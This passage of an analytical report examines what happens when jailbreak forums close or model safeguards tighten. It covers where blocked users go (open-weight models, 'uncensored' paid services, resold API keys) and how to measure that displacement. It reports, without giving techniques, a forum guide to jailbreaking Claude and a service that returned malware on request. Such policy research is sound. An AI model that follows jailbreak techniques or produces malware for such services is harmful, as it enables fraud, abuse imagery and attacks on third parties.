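Small groups that survive a closure can look more active than they are. After the moves that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied, the average user posted more on the new site than the average user had on Reddit, because the less committed users had stayed behind. But the researchers also matched usernames across the two sites and found that the typical migrant from r/The_Donald posted about 43% less than before, and the typical migrant from r/Incels about 31% less. The heaviest posters cut back most, to around a quarter of their earlier output, while the lightest at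 least doubled theirs. Some of this difference between heavy and light posters would have appeared anyway, because people who are unusually active or quiet in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

The r/The_Donald community also became more toxic after it moved. The share of toxic posts about its main targets rose by about 42% at first and then began to decline. The r/Incels community showed no significant change. At Kiwi Farms, newcomers were two to two and a half times as toxic as usual for their first two weeks before they settled down. Closing a forum can make the remaining members more extreme, but it doesn't always do so.

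Successor sites do not always last. Reagle's lecture slides, *Community fission*, give the example of Ovarit, which moderators of a banned feminist subreddit launched a month after the ban in 2020. It gained more than 1,600 users within weeks but announced in April 2025 that it was closing.

Halving the output of a jailbreak community may achieve less than halving that of a hate forum. Targets of hate see less abuse when there are fewer posts, but a single working jailbreak can serve everyone who copies it. Most of the jailbreaks shared in 2023 came from people outside the persistent core, so the supply could fall sharply if a closure deters those people. But if a few skilled members remain and trade techniques among themselves, the damage could continue with far fewer posts.

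### What providers no longer see

Providers also learn from public forums which techniques are working. Their staff can read a new technique on the day it appears, test it and repair the model. Members know this, which is why some Discord users kept their prompts off public platforms in 2023.

If 10 people a day copy a technique from a public forum and the provider fixes the weakness after five days, the earlier formula gives a total use of 125 user-days (5 × 5²). If the provider persuades the platform to close the forum, perhaps only one person a day will learn the next technique, through a private group, and total use after T days will be 0.5 × T².

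| Working life in the private group | Total use |
|---|---|
| 5 days | 12.5 user-days |
| 10 days | 50 user-days |
| 16 days | 128 user-days |
| 60 days | 1,800 user-days |

In this example the closure reduces adoption by 90%, but the benefit disappears once secrecy makes the technique last about three times as long. A small group would eventually run out of new members, though this doesn't change the result much. With only 50 members, the last figure would be 1,750. The people left in a private group are also more likely than casual readers of a public forum to want something harmful.

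Nobody has measured how much longer techniques last in private, and the closest studies did not address it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose to study communities that had moved to public websites, and they note that studying a loose network of private channels would have raised further technical and ethical difficulties.

Providers can also find techniques without reading public forums. They can search their own logs, which record attempts regardless of where users learned the method, and they can pay for reports. Investigators can also join many supposedly private groups, because people who run them have to admit strangers if they want new members. A provider that does these things well loses less information when a public forum closes. A provider that relies on reading Reddit should consider what information it would lose before asking Reddit to close a forum.

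Early warning is much less useful for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair them after release. If members share an adapter that makes sexual images of a particular actress, the developer can do little with that information, and more people can download the adapter while the page stays up.

### Free speech, research and narrower rules

Most of what people say on a jailbreak forum is lawful, and closing the forum silences everyone because of what some members did. Vu and colleagues argue that taking down a site a whole community relies on will often be hard to defend as proportionate. They also worry about who decides whether to take a site down. Cloudflare said at the end of August 2022 that it would rather act on a court order than on popular opinion, but three days later it dropped Kiwi Farms, citing an immediate threat to human life and a legal process that was too slow.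 A forum about chatbots seldom presents such an emergency, so there is usually time to give a warning, explain the reasons and hear an appeal.

Researchers also lose evidence when a platform bans a forum. When Reddit banned the 2,000 subreddits in 2020, it also cut off access to their history, so Di Lizia and Shevchenko had to work without the last two and a half months of comments. A team that wanted to repeat the 2023 research on r/ChatGPTJailbreak would now have to find its data elsewhere. Platforms could reduce this loss by keeping an archive for approved researchers, with images of victims removed.

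A platform can answer much of the free-speech objection by restricting the abuse of real people and leaving discussion of model weaknesses alone. It would remove requests to undress someone in a photograph, the resulting images, and adapters trained on a person's likeness without their consent. Members could still discuss why a filter fails or show that a chatbot will write an obscene limerick. Reddit cited its existing rule against intimate media made without consent to explain the removals in the case WIRED found.

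One precedent is Reddit's closure of r/deepfakes in February 2018, when the forum had nearly 90,000 subscribers. People had used it to share fake pornographic videos of real women. According to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), Reddit left up several offshoots that did not allow pornography, including r/SFWdeepfakes and r/FakeApp, where people could still discuss the technology. Vice also found that makers of the pornographic videos had already set up Discord channels and websites, so the narrow ban protected lawful discussion but did not stop the abuse.

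It is hard to separate harmless posts from harmful ones when the same technique serves both purposes. A prompt that gets an image generator to show an invented adult in a bikini may work equally well on a photograph of a classmate, and the post need not mention her. For hosted models, a forum could require members to report such a technique to the provider and withhold the details until a fix is ready. The provider would still get an early warning, and most readers would not get a working copy. The rule would depend on moderators being willing to enforce it.

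Platforms can give moderators a reason to act by raising the penalty in steps, from removing posts to quarantine and then closure. Chandrasekharan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people see graduated penalties as more legitimate. But a warning also gives members time to prepare. Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald in June 2019, and by November a moderator was asking members to bookmark the independent site that they moved to in February 2020. That risk is easier to accept on a forum where many members have lawful interests than on one that exists to make sexual images of real people.

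## Where blocked users go, and how to measure it

When a provider patches a model or a platform closes a forum, some of the people affected give up, while others find a different model, site or method to get the same result. Critics of situational crime prevention have long argued that this displacement cancels most of the gains. But a measure sometimes also reduces offending beyond the places or targets it covered, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

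### How often displacement happens

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for police, lists five forms of displacement. The table gives an example of each from model misuse. Its figures come from *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), a review of 102 evaluations of situational measures. Many evaluations tested for more than one form, so there are far more checks for displacement than evaluations.

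| What changes | Example from model misuse | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A user whom Grok's public account refuses makes the same image in the Grok app | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | A fraudster who cannot make fake profile pictures for romance scams turns to phishing | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Someone who cannot jailbreak Claude tries DeepSeek | 80 | 33% | 24% |
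| Method | Someone making sexual images stops jailbreaking a hosted model and uses an adapter | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | A suspended user waits for the suspension to end and tries again | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All forms | | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The evaluations found displacement and diffusion about equally often. Thirteen had enough data to compare displacement to other places with the original gain, and on average the displacement was smaller. Most of those measures were therefore worth having even where some crime moved.

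Much of this good news comes from the checks on place. In the other four rows, the evaluations found displacement in 84 of 300 checks (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). These less favourable figures may be the better guide here, because a blocked jailbreaker is more likely to change models or methods than to move to another physical location.

The true rate of displacement could also be higher than the table suggests. Guerette and Bowers counted any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the evaluations had weak designs. Most followed offenders for less than two years. Guerette adds that some displacement is undetectable because offenders switch to crimes that are harder to notice, such as internet fraud.

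Displacement can also change how much harm people do. A scammer who moves to a weaker model and writes less convincing messages does less harm, which Guerette calls benign displacement. He calls it malign when the result is worse, which could happen if a teenager who couldn't get a silly picture from a commercial image generator asked for help on a board and met people who make sexual images of their classmates. Displacement can also make serious offenders harder for providers to detect. A hosted service may report someone who asks for child sexual abuse material, but nobody sees what the same person generates with a model on their own computer.

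### Who is likely to move

According to Guerette, displacement depends on how much people want the result, how well they know the alternatives and how close those alternatives are. A casual shoplifter whose local supermarket has improved its security is unlikely to travel to a distant one. Career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to keep looking.

On this account, a novelist whose chatbot refuses to write a murder scene will probably try another chatbot, which takes a minute, but will not set up a model at home. A hobbyist who wants to get past a particular model's safeguards has no reason to switch to a model without any. A fraudster will use the cheapest tool that works. People who make sexual images of real women may be the most likely to switch tools, because they want a specific result and can already learn about the alternatives on their forums.

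The teaching in technique-sharing communities matters because unfamiliarity is one of the main things that keeps offenders from moving to new targets. Members can ask each other which model's safeguards are currently easiest to get around, while a burglar has to learn a new neighbourhood alone. These are predictions, though, and Guerette warns that researchers have hardly tested the theory behind them.

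Diffusion can occur because offenders often don't know exactly what a new measure covers, so they overestimate the risk or effort and avoid nearby targets as well. When Swedish banks and shops introduced new identification procedures, cheque fraud fell sharply and other plausible crimes did not rise. A fraudster banned by one AI company might likewise assume that its competitors have been warned and avoid them for a while, but nobody appears to have measured whether this happens.

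### Whether the pattern holds online

The best evidence on displacement online comes from police action against booters, which are attack-for-hire websites. On 14 December 2022, the FBI, with British and Dutch police, seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half the booters operating at the time. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, tracked what happened next using visits to the seized addresses and four separate records of attacks.

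| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Fell by 20–40% for up to six weeks | No clear effect |

The sellers moved to new web addresses easily, but most of their customers did not follow them. The new addresses received 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had, even though many differed only in their ending. About three-quarters of the IP addresses used to visit seized sites were used to visit only one of them, which suggests that many customers knew of no other booter.

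Attacks recovered anyway, which Vu and colleagues attribute mostly to small new booters, although they could not follow individual customers from one service to another. Even the six-week fall may be partly seasonal, since attacks often decline around Christmas.

The first effect of the seizures fits the offline finding that displacement is partial, but the later recovery does not. The gains would have counted as a success after one month, but they had disappeared after two. Anyone evaluating a fix to a model should therefore keep measuring for several months, especially since alternatives to a hosted model are easier to find than a new booter, and many are legal.

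### Open-weight models and adapters

Open-weight models are the most complete substitute for a hosted service, because no provider supervises their use. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured the supply for one kind of misuse and found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models for making pictures of identifiable people, nearly all of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models about 15 million times since November 2022.

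Hawkins and colleagues examined 2,000 of the models more closely and found that 96% depicted women. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many models had tags or descriptions that suggested sexual use, although Civitai did not allow sexual images of real people. Most of the models were adapters, which someone with a powerful home computer could make in about 15 minutes.

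These numbers measure supply, and they don't show that safeguards on hosted models drove anyone to Civitai. Many people who downloaded an adapter may never have tried to jailbreak a commercial image generator. Production also sped up after August 2024, when Flux, a new family of open-weight models, came out, so better tools explain at least part of the growth. The counts predate Civitai's May 2025 decision to remove all models of real people.

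After that removal, users reposted roughly a tenth of the deleted models on another site, according to the published counts. This gives a rough estimate of how much of the supply moves when a site removes models. The share would be higher if it included copies that people kept or traded privately.

Open-weight models already work well for making images, as their dominance on 4chan suggests. For malicious code, they were a poorer substitute until the end of 2025, but that disadvantage has since shrunk.

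### Paid "uncensored" services

Someone who does not want to run a model at home can pay for a service advertised as answering anything. Researchers at Indiana University studied 212 such services in 2023 and identified only eight underlying models, along with 182 prompts for getting past the safeguards of public models. Many sellers were evidently charging for access to another company's model.

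A more recent example is Luciferus, which the security company Sophos found advertised on the Exploit forum in August 2026. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that the seller claimed to have its own model. Sophos could not confirm this and thought, with low confidence, that the service was built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The monthly price was $35 to $75 in the forum advertisement and $22 to about $47 on the service's own website.

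Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple piece of malware and received code, but did not run it. The test shows that the service accepts such requests, but not whether its answers are any good. If Luciferus does run on an open-weight model, it should keep answering these requests for as long as the seller keeps it online, so customers are buying reliable access as much as a model that will accept the requests.

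Other services still depend on a mainstream provider. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking forum member called Trim, whom the security company Cato Networks had been following. Trim posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude on 31 March 2026. By 21 June, less than three months later, Trim was advertising a tool that searches websites for weaknesses and relies partly on a jailbroken Claude.

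Because of that dependence, Anthropic could repair the weakness and make Trim's tool less useful to every customer at once, including people who have never visited the forum. This would be a form of diffusion, since it would protect targets well beyond Anthropic's own accounts. The tool also uses a second model, GLM-5, so it might not stop working altogether.

Sophos and Cato Networks both sell protection against attacks and benefit when people worry about new ones. Their findings are specific enough to be useful, but a single advertisement is weak evidence of a trend. Neither company reports how many people paid for these products, and Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers.

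### Stolen and resold access

Trim claimed to have bought access to Claude from a Telegram reseller for $4. The buyer of a resold or stolen key gets the same model as an honest customer, often for much less.

Resold access gets around bans, usage limits and identity checks, but the model's training and filters still apply, so a buyer who wants forbidden output also needs a jailbreak.

| Substitute | Cost | Quality | Skill needed | Safeguards that remain |
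|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model or adapter | Free to download, but may need an expensive computer | Good for images, improving for code | Some to run a model, more to make an adapter | The model's training, which an adapter can change |
| Paid "uncensored" service | $22–75 a month for Luciferus | Uncertain, since the seller may hide which model it uses | Very little | Few or none, if the advertising is true |
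| Stolen or resold access | $4 for Trim's key | The same as the mainstream model | Little to buy it, more to jailbreak the model | Training and filters |

Which safeguard a provider strengthens therefore affects where blocked users are likely to go. Stricter account rules make resold keys more attractive, while better filters make those keys less attractive and favour open-weight models and paid services. A $35 subscription will hardly deter a fraudster who earns $1,000 a month from a scam, but most people who want one obscene story will not pay for it. For them, the safeguard has probably worked without much displacement.

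### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Hughes and colleagues found little disruption from AI on cybercrime forums up to the end of 2025. But in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were using software that others had written to test defences, in which AI agents do much of the work. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as explaining that costs had fallen because people could combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

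Three weeks earlier, British officials were warning mainly about the future. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding and fixing far more vulnerabilities than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. Either the evidence built up quickly in November, or the two statements refer to different things, since attackers can use AI to exploit old vulnerabilities faster without using the newly discovered ones.

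The Cambridge findings and the NCSC's report can both be right, because the former cover what people wrote on forums, mostly before 2026, and the latter covers attacks that organisations reported in autumn 2026. The attackers may not post on those forums. Models also improved a great deal in between, so novices who found open-weight models useless in 2025 may have found them worth using by September 2026.

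It is less clear whether the rise is displacement. Open-weight models and resold keys are ways to avoid a provider's account rules, so safeguards on hosted models evidently did not stop these attackers. But the safeguards displaced them only if a hosted model such as ChatGPT or Claude had refused them, and some may have chosen an open-weight model because it was cheap or because the attack software already supported it.

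The NCSC also said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave typical attackers no capability they could not already get. An organisation that installs security updates promptly is therefore better protected whichever model an attacker uses. Ordinary security is a useful complement to safeguards because it still works when blocked users switch to another model.

### Measures aimed at the substitutes

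A provider has little power over models it does not run, so governments, police and hosting sites have to take most of the measures against the models that blocked users switch to. The European Union now bans "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission, the ban began to apply in December 2026 as part of the AI Act.

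The ban should work best against commercial apps, which have to advertise, take payments and appear in app stores or search results. Those apps matter because they suit people who would never learn to use an adapter, such as schoolchildren who want to humiliate a classmate. The ban will probably do much less about adapters that people have already downloaded. It is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

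Police can also prepare for displaced users. Before the booter seizures, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) set up fake booter sites that let visitors register and later showed them a warning. Vu and colleagues counted 7,001 visits over about two months, with a peak in late December. Interest faded within about a week, but the agency's main aim was to make customers distrust every booter they found. A fake "uncensored" model could have a similar effect on fraudsters, who already suspect that many of these services are scams.

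Removing substitutes from search results is less dramatic, but the effects may last longer. The NCA sent Google at least 25 removal requests between April and August 2024, and booters have since almost disappeared from Google's results. Like hiding a forum from search, this would mainly affect newcomers.

Providers can do the most about stolen and resold access, because the keys work on their own systems. As with replacement accounts, cancelling keys quickly raises the buyer's costs. If each $4 key lasts only an hour, access costs $96 a day. But the provider has to warn the rightful customer quickly, or the cancellation may take that customer's product offline.

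Open-weight models are the hardest substitute to restrict. Hawkins and colleagues point out that developers cannot completely prevent people from using them to make deepfakes, because retraining works so well. Hosting sites can still make adapters harder to find, which mainly affects people who would not make their own.

### The weighted displacement quotient

To judge whether a safeguard has reduced misuse or only moved it, someone has to count misuse in more than one place. The usual measure is the weighted displacement quotient, from Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*. It uses counts from before and after a measure in three places, which for AI models could be:

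- A, the service that the measure protects
- B, the substitute that blocked users are most likely to choose
- C, a comparison that the measure does not affect but that follows the same general trends.

The quotient is

change in (B ÷ C) / change in (A ÷ C)

Dividing by C removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as a general increase in the use of AI.

Suppose a provider introduces a new filter against sexual images of real people. Monthly incidents on its own service (A) fall from 100 to 60, while those on a rival service (B) rise from 200 to 210. The comparison figure (C) stays at 1,000. B ÷ C rises by 0.01, from 0.20 to 0.21, and A ÷ C falls by 0.04, from 0.10 to 0.06. The quotient is 0.01 ÷ −0.04 = −0.25, which means the 10 extra incidents on the rival service offset a quarter of the 40 prevented on the provider's own, leaving a net reduction of 30 a month.

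| Quotient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Benefits spread, and the spread is larger than the original gain |
| Between 0 and 1 | Benefits spread to the substitute |
| 0 | No sign of displacement or diffusion |
| Between −1 and 0 | Displacement cancels part of the gain |
| −1 | Displacement cancels the whole gain |
| Below −1 | Displacement is larger than the gain |

The quotient makes sense only if misuse of A fell relative to C, since otherwise there is no gain to lose.

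Guerette gives a real example from Lancashire, England, where police and other services tried to reduce crime in a deprived neighbourhood. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 there and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, while they rose from 308 to 318 in a comparison area. These counts give a quotient of about +0.26, so the surrounding area benefited too. The guide prints 0.411, which appears to be an arithmetic mistake.

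The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. If C in the filter example had risen from 1,000 to 1,100, B ÷ C would have fallen from 0.200 to about 0.191, and A ÷ C from 0.100 to about 0.055. The quotient would then be +0.2, and the evaluator would report that the benefits had spread, with the same counts for both services as before.

Chance can also distort the quotient. Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, explains that nobody can calculate confidence intervals for it, so he devised an alternative statistic that allows them. A rough calculation shows why they matter. If incidents occur independently, the rival service's change from 200 to 210 has a standard error of √(200 + 210), or about 20, so the underlying change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 30 to a rise of 50. Dividing by the protected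 service's fall of 40 gives quotients ranging from +0.75, which indicates substantial diffusion, to −1.25, which indicates displacement that more than cancels the gain.

If the counts were a hundred times larger, the rise would be 1,000 with a standard error of about 200, and would be unlikely to be due to chance. A large provider may well have that many incidents. The true standard error would still be larger than this calculation suggests, because one persistent user can cause hundreds of incidents.

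### Why the counts are hard to get

Providers know only about the misuse they detect, and a new safeguard often also improves detection. Suppose actual misuse falls from 200 incidents to 150, while the share the provider detects rises from 50% to 80%. The recorded count would rise from 100 to 120, a 20% increase, even though actual misuse fell by a quarter.

Counting misuse of the substitute is even harder. A model on a home computer leaves no record for anyone else to read, and download counts are a poor measure of use because one person may use an adapter a thousand times and another may never open it. Blocked users can also scatter across dozens of services, so a count from any one of them can miss most of the displacement. Combining the counts from all the services can hide the displacement in a much larger total. If 40 displaced incidents are added to 100,000, the increase is 0.04%,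 which is too small to notice.

It is also hard to find a comparison that displaced users cannot reach. A police analyst can choose a similar neighbourhood on the other side of the city, but someone with a browser can reach any AI service as easily as any other. If some blocked users move to the comparison, C rises, and the safeguard looks more effective than it is.

A provider could avoid part of this problem by first introducing a safeguard in a few randomly chosen countries. Researchers could then survey users there and elsewhere about which other tools they had tried, and compare the answers. Few fraudsters would answer honestly, but hobbyists and annoyed users might.

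Researchers can also count victims, whichever tool the offender used. If reports of fake intimate images to hotlines and schools fell in those countries but not in the others, displacement could not have cancelled the whole gain. But reporting habits vary, and many victims never learn that an image exists. Counting victims also misses misuse that has no identifiable victim.

### What a before-and-after comparison cannot prove

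Because comparisons are so hard to find, researchers sometimes use a single series and look for a change after a particular date. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, used this design to examine whether generative AI had increased cybercrime. They analysed about 464 million reported malicious internet addresses and 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams, covering roughly a year before and a year after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Their model was

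reports = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × (1 after the release, 0 before) + β₃ × time since the release + error

The term β₁ measures the trend before the release, β₂ a sudden jump at the release, and β₃ any change in the trend afterwards. This is better than comparing one year's average with the next year's, because a steady rise that began long before ChatGPT will not look like an effect of ChatGPT.

However, any other change around that date also appears in the model as an effect of the release. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks earlier. Its collapse could have led to scams aimed at its customers, or made people more likely to report scams of any kind. The websites that collect these reports may also have become better known. Using two datasets does not solve the problem if outside events affected both.

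The date is also debatable. Companies were already selling access to generative models before ChatGPT, and criminals who adopted them did so over months, so there is no single day on which an effect should appear. Luu and Samuel acknowledge that adding a control series would help rule out other explanations, but they do not include one in their equation.

A control series, which tracks an offence that a chatbot cannot help with, such as phone theft, could change the conclusion. If reports of scams and phone thefts both rose by 30% after the release, something other than ChatGPT would probably explain both increases. If phone thefts stayed level, the case against ChatGPT would be stronger, although the collapse of FTX could still explain the cryptocurrency scams.

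A provider would have difficulty identifying displacement from download counts alone. If it strengthens its image filter in August and adapter downloads rise in September, the filter may have driven people away. But when Flux came out in August 2024, people began making more adapters without any such push, and download counts would look much the same in either case.
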